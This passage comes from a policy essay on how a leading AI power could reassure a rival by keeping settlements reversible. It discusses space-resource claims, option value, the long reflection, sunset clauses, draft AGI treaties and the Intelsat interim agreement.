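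Distance also makes later revision impractical, because news that someone had conquered a neighbouring galaxy could take millions of years to arrive, and so could any response. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) therefore proposes that every probe carry an AI system strong enough to enforce a short universal code wherever the probe settles. The code would protect property and forbid acts that could destroy the universe or cause suffering on an astronomical scale. Launches might have to wait until people had agreed on the rules, and legitimate authorities could send updates afterwards. The proposal's defenders accept that this would itself be a lock-in event, and that a bug shared by all the enforcing systems would endanger every colony at once. A reversibility guarantee would face the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because the procedure for changing the rules would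 have to be aboard before launch.

Existing law offers weak protection. The Outer Space Treaty bans national appropriation, but according to Common Wealth's *Star Wars*, lawyers and lobbyists dispute whether the ban covers private companies or resources that have been extracted. A leader could claim to honour the treaty while its companies took one asteroid after another.

Forethought suggests several ways to delay a grab for space resources. States could ban owning or using certain kinds or quantities of them, or require multilateral approval before anyone claims them. New laws could require international agreement for travel beyond the solar system, or allow it only for verified scientific purposes. Restrictions could also take effect only after a trigger, such as the start of an intelligence explosion or the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's.

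A dormant rule places no requirements on companies today, which makes it easier to accept. But the 1% trigger may leave little time. If the space economy doubled every six months while Earth's economy stayed the same size, it would grow from 1% of Earth's economy to equal it in a little over three years. That is a short time to negotiate who owns the solar system, so the parties would have to agree beforehand on what happens when the trigger is reached.

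In *Space governance*, 80,000 Hours doubts that long delays are realistic, because they can require more multilateral agreement than states are likely to reach. It thinks settling in advance how to allocate property and resolve disputes is especially promising. For a reversibility guarantee, that would mean forbidding exclusive permanent titles and recording every claim as provisional in a shared register. Companies could still mine, but a later conference would know who held what and could reallocate it.

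Goldstein and Salib think the danger of early claims is exaggerated. Rockefeller and Carnegie gained enormous early advantages in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets. Trade moves resources to whoever can use them best, and an owner who hoards them encourages others to invent substitutes. If a company still grows too powerful, a democracy can break it up, as the United States did with Standard Oil. Goldstein and Salib prefer clear, medium-sized property rights, even if they go to whoever claims them first, to common ownership or tiny shares for everyone. Common ownership weakens the incentive to put resources to use, and tiny shares make every deal slow and expensive.

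Goldstein and Salib also argue that two civilisations could still gain from trade by specialising. One might develop better engines and the other better computers, and both could then reach or use more of the universe. This is their reply to an argument that trade might stop altogether. On that argument, any exchange seems to leave one civilisation worse off if both want as many resources as possible, value every extra unit equally and do not care when they get it.

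Their case is strong for companies within a functioning state but much weaker for a leader and its rival. Washington could break up Standard Oil because it had authority over the company, but no one would have that authority over Washington. Trade also leaves the first owner with the proceeds, so a rival could buy an asteroid from the leader and use it well while the leader grew steadily richer and stronger. Goldstein and Salib themselves describe a future in which bargaining becomes so cheap that the remaining question is largely "who starts with what", and a rival would want the guarantee to keep that question open.

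### What an open choice is worth

Keeping all these choices open has drawbacks, and economists have a way to estimate when it is worthwhile. Two papers introduced it. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility*, argued that uncertainty about environmental costs calls for more caution before irreversible steps. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages will make irreversible choices too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

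Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the reasoning with a tract of land that its owner can develop now, develop later or preserve. Development is irreversible. Let *D* be the future benefit of developed land and *W* the future benefit of wild land, both unknown today. An owner who waits will learn both and pick the larger. An owner who ignores the chance to learn can only compare the averages. Writing E for the average over all possible futures, the option value is

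E[max(*W*, *D*)] − max(E[*W*], E[*D*]).

Option value is never negative, because an informed choice is on average at least as good as an uninformed one. But waiting also has drawbacks, so a positive option value does not always justify it.

The same reasoning applies to a settlement. Suppose the leader can choose settlement A or B, and A is right with probability 0.6. A right choice is worth 100 and a wrong one 20. Fixing A now is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68. If the parties keep the choice open, learn which settlement is right and always correct a mistake, they get 100, minus whatever they lose by keeping it open. If that loss is 10, keeping the choice open is worth 90.

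Keeping the choice open is worth 32 before subtracting the cost of doing so and 22 after. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that economists use "option value" for both quantities. The larger is the value of learning, and the smaller is the net value of keeping the choice open. The decision should be based on the net value.

Fisher stresses that waiting has value only if the decision-maker learns something and can still act on it. In his model, the same owner learns and acts. After a settlement, the rival might discover that A was a mistake while the leader still controlled whether it could be changed. Let *r* be the chance that a needed revision succeeds. Keeping the choice open is then worth 58 + 32*r*.

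| Chance that a needed revision succeeds | Value of keeping the choice open | Gain over fixing A now |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58 | −10 |
| about 31% | 68 | 0 |
| 50% | 74 | 6 |
| 100% | 90 | 22 |

The parties do better to fix A and save the expense of keeping the choice open unless revision would succeed more than about 31% of the time. The option value of a guarantee therefore depends on whether anyone can enforce it. In this example, a clause that the leader can always block has a negative net value.

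According to an OECD chapter on the subject, the value of keeping a choice open requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to gather new information. A leader could therefore also make the reopening procedure useless, while leaving it intact, by suppressing research into the settlement's effects.

The cost of 10 may also be too low. The online essay *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* notes that delay often reduces the benefits of an action and sometimes means missing the chance to act. In the example, if half of all needed revisions succeed, openness is not worthwhile if it costs more than 16.

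The calculation gives a leader a reason to keep the settlement open only if the leader doubts its own judgment. A leader certain that A is right expects 100 from making A permanent and 90 from leaving the settlement open. It will give up that 10 to reassure its rival only if preventing sabotage or war is worth more.

### Protections that should be hard to reverse

The example so far leaves out the risk that later rulers will replace a good settlement with a bad one. For some rules, this risk outweighs all the benefits of keeping the choice open. Suppose people are 99% sure that a ban on slavery is right, and use the same values of 100 and 20. Making the ban permanent is worth 99.2. Even if keeping it open had no other drawback and later generations corrected every real mistake, a chance of just over 1% that they would wrongly repeal a good ban would make permanence the better choice.

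But confidence alone is a dangerous test for deciding which choices to close. Forethought observes that leaving one's values open to change can seem reckless to anyone, whether a democrat who fears a future fascist regime or a fascist who fears a future democracy. The framers of the American constitution used entrenchment to protect slavery, barring any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves.

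A better test is whether breaking the rule would destroy people's ability to object. People who are dead or enslaved cannot ask to reopen the settlement, so bans on killing and enslaving them keep more choices open than they close. Rules against manufacturing voters pass the test for the same reason. Goldstein and Salib think many such rules would need constitutional protection so that an ordinary majority could not change them. They also think all parties should prefer these rules when nobody knows who would win a contest to create the most votes.

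The list of choices to lock in should still be short. Forethought notes that a code for space colonies could block moral and social progress if it were too broad and too hard to update, but would invite abuse if it were too easy to change. Most of the settlement, including taxes, borders and shares of resources, fails the test for being locked in and should stay open.

The right to reopen the settlement belongs on the list too. Goldstein and Salib draw on a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson in which a rich elite promises to share its wealth while the poor are strong enough to revolt. The poor expect the elite to withdraw the money once the danger has passed, so the promise does not calm them. Giving them the vote works better because taking it away would require broad consent or a coup. A rival faces the same problem if it accepts the leader's promise while it can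 still do damage but expects to be weaker later. The leader should therefore not be able to repeal the right to reopen the settlement without the rival's consent.

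## Postponing permanent decisions through a long reflection

Two governments could argue for years over which choices to protect and still not agree before one of them gains a decisive lead. They could instead agree to postpone permanent decisions until both know more. The best-known proposal of this kind is the long reflection, a period in which humanity keeps itself safe, avoids irreversible steps and works out what future is worth having. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill developed it to prevent moral catastrophe, not to reassure a frightened government. A leader that wanted to use it for reassurance would have to settle many details they left open.

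### Safety first, then reflection, then action

Ord's *The Precipice* divides humanity's future into three stages. People first reduce the risk of extinction or permanent collapse to a low level and keep it there, which Ord calls existential security. They then reflect, and try to realise their full potential only afterwards, perhaps by settling other galaxies. MacAskill follows the same order in an interview reproduced in *Quotes about the long reflection*, by the forum writer MichaelA (2020). He suggests that once extinction risk is close to zero, ten billion people might spend 10,000 years debating what is valuable.

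The case for waiting rests on past moral mistakes. MacAskill points out that Aristotle was brilliant and cared deeply about ethics, yet defended slavery because he thought some people could not live well without it. People today probably make errors just as serious. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay by one of MacAskill's colleagues at Forethought, argues that if people had settled space a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them, and that settlers today might take factory farming.

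Estimates of the time needed range from centuries to millions of years. *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia entry on the effective altruism website EA Forum, collects several. Ord proposes "centuries (or more)", Oxford's Global Priorities Institute "perhaps tens of thousands of years", and Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, thousands or millions of years. MacAskill once suggested a million. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he calls for "many centuries", a passage quoted in the economist Robin Hanson's review, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. MacAskill compares humanity to a person choosing a career, who should think about it for at least a few minutes. Tens of thousands of years is a similar share of the life of a civilisation that may last billions of years.

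No government could credibly promise to wait that long, and Ord does not think every decision requires it. He thinks people need only be confident enough about the broad shape of what they are aiming at, without having a finished ethics, before each bold step that might lock in much of the future. Life and progress in most areas would continue. He suggests the Renaissance as a model because its intellectual projects spanned several centuries and many fields. This qualification makes the idea much more useful between states, because they can set a separate waiting time for each kind of act. A treaty could require ten years of study before anyone claims an asteroid belt, and far longer before anyone launches probes to another galaxy.

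In the discussion below Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord also clarified that he had imagined the reflection taking place before superintelligence, with the help of narrower and safer tools, so superintelligence itself would be among the things to postpone. A rival can still object and be heard if the waiting period begins before superintelligence, but if it begins afterwards, the leader may already have whatever advantage the rival feared.

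### Rules for a waiting period

MacAskill has said he would like others to work out how a long reflection would be structured. A version that two hostile governments could sign would have to specify which acts it suspends, who decides whether it covers new ones, who can grant exceptions, and when the suspension ends.

The list of suspended acts could start with the steps most likely to determine the future permanently, such as permanent claims in space and AI enforcement without an amendment procedure. It should also include less obvious acts, such as sending a message to an extraterrestrial civilisation or launching a self-replicating probe. The message could not be recalled, nor could the probe once it had left the solar system at high speed. Anything not on the list would stay legal, so farmers, hospitals and most companies would never have to ask permission.

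No list drawn up in advance would be complete, so someone has to decide whether new acts are reversible as they come up. A leader that did this alone would be tempted to call all its own projects reversible. If the rival did it alone, it could halt the leader's economy by objecting to everything. As one compromise, either side could suspend an act for ninety days while a joint panel considers it. Limiting each side to a fixed number of objections a year would encourage it to save them for the acts it fears most.

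The panel also needs a rule for ties. If a tie lets the act go ahead, the leader only has to appoint loyal members to get its way, but if a tie keeps the act suspended, the rival has a veto. A reasonable rule would keep an act suspended after a tie if it is on the original list, and let any other act proceed.

Deciding how to allow exceptions is harder. Ord suggests delaying people's ability to choose dangerous options, or requiring a large supermajority, as constitutions often do. But a supermajority protects a rival only if the rival's own vote is necessary. If the leader and nine allies hold ten of eleven votes, they can pass anything under a 90% rule. So an exception should require the consent of both sides. In an emergency, such as an asteroid on course for Earth, the leader could act first, but its permission would lapse within weeks unless the rival confirmed it.

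Ideally, the reflection period would end when people had converged on a view of what matters, or on a set of views that could coexist. One suggestion is to continue as long as people still change their minds in response to new arguments. But a government that controlled the media could easily fake this test by settling people's opinions whenever it wanted the period to end, so both sides should have to agree to end it.

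They would also need a fallback in case they never agreed. MacAskill once raised the idea of dividing the universe equally among ten billion people, which might give each of them a thousand galaxies, and then letting them trade. Any fallback will affect the negotiations from the first day. If it gave the leader 90% of the resources in dispute, the leader would refuse any offer of less and wait for the fallback.

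### Viatopia and the short reflection

MacAskill now presents the long reflection as one example of a broader idea. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines a viatopia ("by way of this place") as an intermediate society that is heading for a nearly ideal future but hasn't decided what that future is. MacAskill contrasts this with utopianism, which chooses an ideal society and aims for it, and with "protopianism", which deals with the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks a society can improve its position without knowing its destination, much as lost hikers can climb to higher ground.

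He suggests a viatopia would have goods that are useful whatever people want, including material abundance, scientific knowledge, gains from trade and a very low risk of catastrophe. It would keep a wide variety of futures possible and let better arguments win over time. It would also be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn these arrangements.

A rival could want all of these things and still find viatopia unsettling, because its definition does not specify who is in charge. MacAskill's formal version requires a society's expected value to be at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. Goldstein and Salib imagine a choice between a liberal society certain to achieve 45% of the maximum and a seizure of power by a small, well-meaning group with a 20% chance of reaching 50%. The seizure is worth only 10% of the maximum in expectation, but it offers the only chance of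 a formal viatopia. Goldstein and Salib are unsure which option MacAskill's approach would recommend.

The definition does not require maximising the chance of crossing the threshold, so a sensible viatopian would presumably choose the 45%. A rival still has reason to worry that a leader convinced of its good intentions would choose the other option. A reversibility guarantee should therefore turn specific features of viatopia, especially the preserved options, into rights the rival can invoke.

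The "short reflection" is a more modest proposal that deals with states directly. In its starting scenario, a government becomes convinced that a rival will be able to deploy advanced AI within about two years. The government could accept this, threaten the rival, or negotiate. The short reflection is the negotiation, and a longer reflection would follow once the system was in use.

An agreement would have two main parts. The developer would not deploy the system until it had shown the system was aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues the goals its developers intend. The states would also agree on what the system was for. Few would object to cancer research or clean energy, and almost none would accept a system built to spread one country's ideology, but many uses fall in between. For example, research in fundamental physics could lead to new weapons, and a system that can deflect asteroids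 from Earth might also be able to direct one towards it.

The short reflection has a large advantage over the long one in reassuring a rival, because the rival negotiates before deployment, while it can still do damage, and so has some influence over the terms. But an agreement about what a system may be used for does not determine who will hold power ten years later. The states would also have to check that the developer was keeping to the agreed uses, which may be difficult. They could use a short reflection to set the rules for a longer waiting period, but they would still need those rules.

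### Whether a short pause could extend itself

Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* returns to lock-in escape velocity, the process by which a government uses each secure period to win a longer one, and adds that control can extend to more things as well as last longer. A group might at first secure only its hold on office, and fix particular laws or values later. The whole world might agree on a few minimal norms that gradually led to much stricter ones. This could happen without a grand plan, and it could become irreversible well before anyone had the technology to preserve an order indefinitely.

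MacAskill argues in the same essay that reflection could grow in a similar way. The leading country might pause frontier AI development for a month, and by the end its leaders might decide that they need another month, and then several more. Or the country could invite representatives of every state to a convention and give them a month to write a constitution for the world after AGI. They might adopt a temporary one for a year and then renegotiate it. A month is much easier to agree on than a century, and the delegates would decide on each extension with the latest information and better AI advice.

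Whether either process keeps going depends on how the risk of failure changes from one period to the next. The table compares two cases in which the arrangement has a 20% chance of ending in the first period. The risk then stays the same in one case and halves each period in the other.

| Periods | Chance of surviving if the risk stays at 20% | Chance of surviving if the risk halves each period |
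|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 51% | 68% |
| 5 | 33% | 66% |
| 10 | 11% | 65% |

If the risk of the arrangement ending stays constant, it will almost certainly end sooner or later, but if the risk halves each period, the arrangement has about a 65% chance of lasting forever. A government that uses each period to strengthen its control may well reduce its risk in this way. It is less clear that people engaged in a long reflection would.

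A reader raised this problem in the comments on *Bootstrapping to viatopia*. A government that is entrenching itself consistently wants to stay in power, whereas people who are deliberating may change their minds about whether to continue. MacAskill hopes that a little reflection will show them how much more they need. That is possible, but a leader might also use a one-month pause to work out how much it would gain by resuming. Another commenter worried that people who oppose long pauses would expect a one-month pause to lead to longer ones, and so would oppose it from the start.

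The first commenter also pointed out that ever-longer constitutions, lasting first a month and then a year, could amount to gradual lock-in. A rival would struggle to tell the difference, because in both cases an arrangement that began as temporary keeps getting renewed. One test is what would happen if the rival refused to renew. The arrangement is still temporary if both sides would return to negotiations with their positions largely intact. If everything would carry on as before, the leader has already entrenched itself.

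MacAskill notes that a leading country could plausibly pause for a month on its own and still keep its lead. That makes the pause easy to adopt, but it also limits how much it can reassure anyone, because a leader that planned to dominate everyone else could pause for a month without losing its lead too.

### Whether waiting would require a world government

Hanson (2021), the best-known critic of the long reflection, argues in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* that irreversible change is quite common and usually isn't caused by any single person or group. People make many small choices that push in the same direction, and within a few decades these add up to changes so broad that reversing them would be extremely hard. Preventing all practically irreversible change for centuries would mean supervising ordinary life everywhere, whereas preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic means stopping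 a few exceptional events. He thinks any body able to supervise that much would deserve to be called a "world government".

He also doubts that such a period would end. People would get used to a static world of discussion about values, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the period required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever. A treaty that needs both sides' consent to end the waiting carries the same risk, which is another reason to agree on a fallback at the start.

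Hanson returned to the subject in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, which responds to MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. MacAskill suggests that international rules might have to stop any one country from becoming too populous, as antitrust law restrains companies. He also accepts a "lock-in paradox", in which people must lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to promote reflection and limit competition between nations could itself create the permanent dominance MacAskill fears.

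Ord considers much of this criticism a straw man. In his comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, he says that he and MacAskill would delay only radical technologies and choices, such as superintelligence or the settlement of the galaxy, and that neither ever proposed banning all new technologies until they were proved safe. A government could enforce such a delay without policing everyone, because only large organisations could launch interstellar probes or, for now, train the most advanced AI systems.

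Ord's reply answers the charge of world government better than the point about small choices. Suppose the leader and the rival start with equal economies and both obey the moratorium, but the leader's economy grows by 10% a year and the rival's by 3%. After thirty years the leader's economy is about seven times larger, and no panel has had anything to rule on. The rival may then have no practical way to recover its old position. A treaty that suspends particular acts therefore does not preserve the balance of power. To address this, the parties could share the AI systems that drive growth, or review the terms whenever the ratio between their economies doubled, which in this example would first happen in the eleventh year.

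Goldstein and Salib also argue from economic growth that the long reflection is "faint-hearted" liberalism, which sounds liberal in the abstract but risks illiberalism in practice. Even at 3% a year, an economy grows more than 360-fold in two centuries, which brings radical change. If people must prepare for radical change before it happens, they would have to block even modest growth for the whole period. Goldstein and Salib doubt that anyone could do this without bans that a liberal society would reject.

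They also consider a gentler interpretation. Liberal societies have been arguing about what is valuable for centuries, so perhaps the long reflection is already under way. In that case, they do not see what new institutions its supporters are proposing. Ord comes close to accepting this interpretation. He describes the reflection as a continuation of the messy moral progress people have made through philosophy, politics, civil society and religion. He is wary of formalizing it because a formal process could get stuck in a trap.

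His caution makes sense for humanity as a whole, but it creates a problem for a guarantee, because a rival cannot inspect an informal conversation or complain that the other side has violated it. The best compromise may be to write strict rules for the short list of suspended acts and leave the reflection to universities, parliaments, churches and everyone else.

### Whether more time would lead to better decisions

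A stricter moratorium could also make people worse at thinking. According to the "great stagnation" critique, competition keeps beliefs connected to reality, because companies that misunderstand their customers lose money and armies that misunderstand the world lose wars. If a reflection suppressed growth and rivalry for centuries, ideas could more easily spread because they were fun to believe or helped people show their loyalty. Japan largely closed itself off from the world for more than two hundred years, and critics see no great advance as a result. With no growth to share, people would also fight more over what already existed, and they would use moral arguments to win those fights.

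MacAskill sees migration as one source of evidence about which societies are good to live in. But a cap on national populations could force the most attractive countries to close their borders. The whole critique applies mainly to a reflection that stops economic growth, which Ord does not want. The critique is a good reason to keep the list of suspended acts short and to let countries and communities try different ways of living during the reflection.

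Dai's objection would apply even if the economy kept growing. His essay argues that people are too flawed to handle extremely powerful technology, and that this problem is deeper than the lack of thinking time suggested by the name "long reflection". In his view, people have no workable moral theory, are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy, and tend not to notice how bad they are. Much of their moral talk is a contest for status, and flattery or a plausible argument can easily mislead them. He proposes a "Long Self-Correction", an attempt to fix these flaws before anyone builds superintelligence, and admits that it might fail.

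Ord replies that he sees the two projects as parts of the same thing. He takes hope from the moral progress of the last three thousand years, which happened even though few people were free to think about such questions and those who were had little contact with each other. If humanity removes the traps and allows enough time, he expects it to succeed. Dai is less confident about the order of events. He thinks humanity will not be secure until the correction is largely complete, because people could lock in a mistake early, or overestimate their wisdom and stop too soon.

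Dai's argument supports postponing permanent decisions, but it also implies that postponing them is less valuable, because two governments could spend fifty years confirming what they already believed. They would still have avoided a premature decision, so a guarantee between rivals can do some good even if Dai is right about human nature, as long as neither side claims at the end that waiting has made its answer correct.

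AI might greatly shorten the reflection. *For A Deep Reflection* predicts that AI-assisted thinking could at some point achieve more in a few years than people could in a thousand. Goldstein and Salib imagine an AI system that completes the reflection in an hour and reaches conclusions that most people reject. Society could impose these conclusions on everyone, which would be illiberal, or let the system argue for them like anyone else, in which case it might persuade few people. MacAskill prefers something close to the second option. He thinks it would be reckless to tell AI systems to work out what is right and then do it. He would have them offer arguments while people make the judgments, at least at first.

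A rival would have another reason to object to a quick answer, because the AI system would probably belong to the leader. Beijing, for example, would have little reason to accept the moral conclusions of a system that an American company had trained. Each side would need its own AI advisers, or joint access to systems that both had examined.

### What a rival would gain from the delay

Like any reversibility guarantee, a waiting period can reduce only the fear of permanent loss, and only if the leader cannot use the time to make that loss inevitable.

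The order of Ord's stages causes a problem. An objection on the EA Forum is that getting rid of nearly all existential risk would itself require large, irreversible decisions about global governance, space settlement and human enhancement. The reflection is supposed to consider those same decisions. A leader that followed the stages literally could disarm its rivals in the name of safety, take control of the world's advanced chips, and only then open the reflection to everyone else. Ord calls removing every trap before the reflection begins a simplification. For a reversibility guarantee, the moratorium should begin before the leader takes such steps, and any measure the leader justifies on safety grounds should go to the joint panel like any other.

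The leader also should not run the waiting period alone. If it did, it would decide which projects counted as irreversible, control the records of what each side had done, and choose the AI systems that advised everyone. The rival would have to rely on the leader's goodwill, which it doubts. Putting a new world authority in charge would recreate the danger Hanson describes. Running the period jointly would be slow and quarrelsome, and the leader would have to accept that a weaker country could sometimes block its plans.

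In return, the rival would have to accept that some of its objections would fail and that the leader might keep growing faster. It would have good reason to refuse a moratorium that gave it no vote on what counted as irreversible, because it would be agreeing to stay peaceful while it lost the power to object.

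## Sunset clauses and interim agreements

In September 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that every constitution and every law should expire after 19 years. He thought the dead had no right to govern the living, and he took the number from mortality tables, which suggested that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead by then. He thought a right to repeal old laws would not be enough, because factions, bribery and the difficulty of assembling a majority could keep a bad law in force. Madison replied that most property rights depended on law, so each deadline could set off a violent struggle over who owned what, and the country might be left without a government.

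MacAskill quotes Jefferson in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* and similarly proposes that any major new law or institution introduced after advanced AI should lapse, perhaps after 20 years, unless somebody reauthorises it. He worries that AGI could enforce a commitment forever. He thinks time limits make most sense for issues people do not yet know enough about to decide well, such as rights for AI systems, the use of space resources and the governance of AGI projects.

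A sunset clause makes an agreement expire on a set date unless it is renewed. An interim agreement also commits the parties to negotiate a lasting arrangement later. MacAskill mainly wants to keep humanity's options open, but both devices could also reassure a rival, because the leader would have to persuade the rival to renew the settlement. If the settlement instead lasted until amended, the rival would have to persuade a leader that likes it as it is. Expiry helps the rival only if renewal requires its consent and the leader would lose something if the settlement lapsed.

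### What expires, and when

Sunset clauses are better suited to the leader's powers over others, such as extra votes, command of shared AI systems, provisional claims in space, and limits on what the rival may build. The few protections that should be hard to reverse, such as the right to reopen the settlement, should not expire.

Drafters also have to check which obligations end together. Suppose a rival scraps its largest data centres, agrees not to rebuild them, and in return gets to inspect the leader's. If both obligations end after five years, the leader can expel the inspectors the next day, while the rival may need a year to rebuild. The inspections should last at least a year longer than the ban on rebuilding. A rule's effects can also outlast it. Factories built under a ten-year licence to mine an asteroid will still be there when the licence ends, so the licence should specify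 who owns them afterwards.

A calendar date is the easiest trigger to verify, but AI may make any politically normal period too long. METR, an independent AI testing organisation, reported in November 2026 that AI time horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. If that pace held, a five-year term would span about 17 doublings. The best public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours, and 17 doublings would extend that to well over a thousand years of full-time work for one person. Even one year would bring a tenfold increase. Nobody knows whether the trend will continue that long, but governments that sign a five-year agreement can't assume that the world will be similar when they renew it.

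Drafters could tie expiry to an event, such as the arrival of AGI, instead of a fixed date. The clause would then adapt to the pace of progress, but someone would have to decide whether the event had happened. A leader that benefited from the interim terms could keep insisting that its systems were not yet AGI. Adding a latest possible expiry date would limit how long the leader could prolong those terms.

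MacAskill also suggests that a law could end after a certain amount of computation, because a society full of fast-thinking AI systems may live through decades of change in a few calendar years. If the parties set the limit at what the world's AI chips could do in five years at their present capacity, and capacity then doubled every year, the law would expire after a little over two years. A limit on computation needs reliable metering, and it doesn't account for better software, which lets the same chips accomplish more. It would work best alongside a calendar date, with the law ending at whichever came first.

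### Who renews, and what applies if nobody agrees

As with exceptions to a waiting period, renewal should need the consent of both the leader and the rival. A majority of the other members should have to agree too. Requiring all of them to agree would let a small state with little at stake demand concessions in return for its vote. The parties may also want to limit the number of renewals. New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, allowed only one extension, of up to five years.

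The parties also have to decide which terms apply if they miss the deadline. This choice may matter more than the deadline itself, because a party that benefits from those terms has little to lose by stalling.

Suppose a shared AI project earns 100 a year. The interim terms give the leader 60 and the rival 40, and both sides expect a fair renegotiation to give the leader 45 and the rival 55. If the interim terms continue until there is a new agreement, the leader gains 15 from each year of delay. Ending the project at the deadline may put the rival in a worse position, even though it looks more even-handed. If the leader could earn 50 alone and the rival only 10, the rival would lose far more from a breakdown and might accept much less than 55 to avoid one.

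A better default would reduce the leader's share by 5 points a year until the parties agree or the share reaches 45. The leader would then gain 10 from the first year of delay, 5 from the second and nothing after that. The rival would have no reason to hold out longer either, because its share would stop at 55. But the reduction has to happen automatically, and a leader that controls the project's accounts could refuse to pay.

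Treaties have used both of the simpler defaults. New START expired in 2026, after its one extension, and no provision kept its limits in force. The 1964 agreement that founded the satellite organisation Intelsat instead kept its terms in force until new ones replaced them.

### Three drafts and their different endings

Recent proposals for AI treaties differ greatly in how long they would last. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (MacAskill, 2026) sets out a draft treaty under which the United States and a group of allies would build AGI together. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a treaty between the NATO countries and China that would limit the computing power used to train any AI system. The strictest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis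 et al., 2025), a draft by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

| | Forethought | Finke | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Build AGI jointly | Limit AI until the parties agree on when it is safe to continue | Prevent superintelligence until it is safe |
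| Duration | Interim, with definitive arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner | Five years, with a possible two-year extension | Unlimited, with a review conference every three years |
| Withdrawal | No terms given | Four months' notice, after extraordinary events | 12 months' notice, after extraordinary events, and surrender of AI chips |
| If the parties cannot agree on new terms | No terms given | The limits end | The limits stay |

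The founders of MacAskill's treaty would distribute power before they knew what AGI was like. He wants the project to avoid locking in major decisions where possible, so a temporary arrangement makes sense. But the timing is awkward for a rival, because if AGI arrived in 2030, the interim terms, which give the United States most of the votes, could last until 2035, and by then the project might have built superintelligence. Negotiators will know more after AGI, but the strongest party may no longer need an agreement. The draft has no rule for what happens if talks on the definitive terms fail, and it leaves open whether China, which could join but would not be a founder, would help write them. A government that wanted to use this treaty as a reversibility guarantee would have to fill both gaps before signing, and should probably start the second negotiation before AGI.

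Finke's treaty is temporary because its central limit, a cap on computing power, is only a rough measure of danger. The cap could become pointless if researchers learned to make AI safe, and signatories would disagree about whether this had happened. The treaty would therefore create a new organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the cap, and the parties would have five years to accept them. The model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose signatories agreed to study the problem before committing to particular cuts. Because AI advances faster than the ozone layer was depleted, Finke would impose the restrictions from the start and postpone only agreement on the conditions for lifting them.

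The four months' notice is based on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty obtains enough chips to match the signatories and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far took about four months, so a signatory that could leave within that time could stay ahead. Four months is short notice for an international agreement. In a sample of 86 agreements, about 28% had a notice period of four months or less. Finke would drop the right to withdraw if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

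Finke rates a fixed time limit as easy to verify but poorly matched to the actual risk. Companies that expected the treaty to lapse could use its last year to prepare for rapid AI development once it ended, and anyone who wanted to influence the renewal would know when to lobby. The parties might then have to restrict these preparations too, which would be harder to police.

An expiry date would defeat the purpose of the third draft, because the danger of superintelligence does not go away after five years. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares the agreement to those that restrict the spread of nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues also fear that if one country left to build superintelligence, others would follow. To deter this, the draft requires a departing state to destroy or hand over its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips during the 12 months' notice. If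 the state later tries to build superintelligence, the remaining members may sabotage or bomb the project. Scher and colleagues cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, as evidence that ordinary penalties may not be enough.

This right to withdraw does not let a dissatisfied country return to its position before signing. Any amendment needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. China could therefore veto changes, while India, for example, could attend the review conferences and make recommendations but could not force a revision. The draft might satisfy Beijing as protection against American dominance, since nobody would get superintelligence, but it offers much less protection to countries that come to fear the council.

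A single treaty could combine these approaches by giving its parts different lifetimes. Rules against building something catastrophic could last indefinitely, with a demanding procedure for relaxing them, while rules about who votes, who profits and who commands the AI systems could expire every few years. If all the rules had the same lifetime, a rival that wanted to renegotiate its share of the votes would have to threaten everyone's safety to do it.

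### Intelsat

Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, provides the best evidence that temporary terms can persuade other countries to join. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States had the technology and money to build a network alone but chose to build one with its allies.

The US government wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in poorer countries that might otherwise side with Moscow. In 1962 Congress set up a private company, COMSAT, to create a global communications satellite system together with other countries. In *Interview with William Gilbert Carter* (Seavey, 1985), Carter, who handled the subject at the State Department, said that nobody in the government had a plan for the international side when the law passed. The Europeans had no rockets that could launch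 satellites, so they could not realistically build a competing system. They realised that the US could weaken their position by bargaining with each country separately, and they decided to negotiate as a group.

The result was an interim agreement, signed in August 1964. The United States got about 60% of the votes, based on its share of international telephone traffic, and a guarantee that later members would never reduce its share below 50.5%. COMSAT managed the system. The allies got some protection because 14 kinds of important decision needed at least 12.5 percentage points of votes on top of the American share, so at least some Europeans had to agree. On some of those matters, the requirement fell after 60 days of deadlock to 8.5 points, exactly the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan. In practice, the members took most decisions unanimously.

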